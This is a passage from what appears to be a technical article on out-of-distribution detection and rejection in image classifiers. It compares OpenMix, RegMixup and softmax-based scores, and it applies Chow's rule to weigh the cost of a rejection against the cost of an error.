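OpenMix improves on plain training in every column, but it lets through nearly five times as many unknown images as outlier exposure does. The outliers may contribute little to its accuracy, since RegMixup, which blends only known images, reached 97.10%. They seem to help more with detecting mistakes, where RegMixup did worse than plain training.

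The method needs both the reject class and blending. On a smaller network, the reject class without blending reduced the share of accepted mistakes only from 43.33% to 40.03%. Blending without the reject class, with the outlier's part of the target spread evenly over the known classes, raised the share to 61.83%.

On CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial damage, OpenMix also raised the average AUROC for spotting mistakes from 73.28% to 80.44%. This is a gain in reliability, not in accuracy on the damaged images.

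The choice of score used to reject inputs matters too. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on ordinary images, damaged images, unfamiliar subclasses and unknown classes, and no more elaborate score beat a softmax baseline on all of them. When a vision transformer was tested on CIFAR-100 images from subclasses missing from training, the softmax score had an AURC of 0.070 and the Mahalanobis score 0.158 (lower is better). The Mahalanobis score did slightly better, at 0.049 against 0.053, when a network trained on house numbers had to reject CIFAR-10 photographs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky count four studies, including those by Averly and Chao and by Jaeger and colleagues, that found no newer detector better than the softmax score at spotting failures.

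Some papers may have underrated the softmax baseline because of rounding error. At the usual 32-bit precision, many very confident predictions round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. Using 64-bit numbers cut the softmax AURC of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 0.0035 to 0.0010.

### What a rejection costs

People who judge the system as a whole argue that only the wrong answers that get through do harm, so a network is working as it should when it rejects inputs it cannot label. Others argue that a car in snow still belongs to a class the network was trained on, so rejecting the image is a failure that leaves someone else to label it.

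We can put these positions on one scale. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and r for a rejection. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so rejecting has the lower expected penalty whenever p is below 1 − r. Chow derived the optimal rejection rule for classifiers that know the true probabilities. With r at 0.1, the system should reject anything it is less than 90% sure of, and with r at 0.5, anything it is less than 50% sure of. At r = 0 it should reject everything that is not certain, and at r = 1 it should never reject.

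Applied to the worked example, this gives the following total costs, which are the wrong answers plus r times the rejections.

| Training and score | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, softmax | 110 | 152 |
| Entropy regularisation, ImageNet-RC | 121 | 177 |
| Entropy regularisation, TIN-597 | 104 | 157 |
| Plain, energy | 102 | 147 |
| Decoupled uncertainty learning, ImageNet-RC | 77 | 132 |

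Entropy regularisation with TIN-597 outperforms the plain softmax system if a rejection is weighted at less than about a third of an error, and does worse if the weight is higher. It outperforms the plain network with the energy score only if a rejection is weighted at less than about a fiftieth of an error.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Calling a car a truck may hardly matter to a driving system, while calling a deer a patch of road could be fatal. If rejections carry no penalty, the ImageNet-RC network outperforms the plain softmax system once an error on an unknown object is weighted more than 1.2 times as heavily as an error on a known one. A low penalty for rejections is reasonable in a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan anyway, but not in a fast-moving car with no driver to take over.

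When it is hard to say how much worse an error is than a rejection, it may be easier to set a limit on one of them. Zhu and colleagues plot accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share rejected. Using such a plot, a clinic that can review one scan in ten would pick the system with the highest accuracy at 10% rejection, and one that needs 99% accuracy would pick the system that reaches it with the fewest rejections.

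The penalty for rejecting an input affects which of two systems is better only when one of them gives up correct answers to avoid errors. Decoupled uncertainty learning keeps its accuracy on noisy images, so in this example it has the lowest overall penalty at every r up to 1. The 95% assumption may also overstate its performance the most, because its detection score rises steeply as noise increases.
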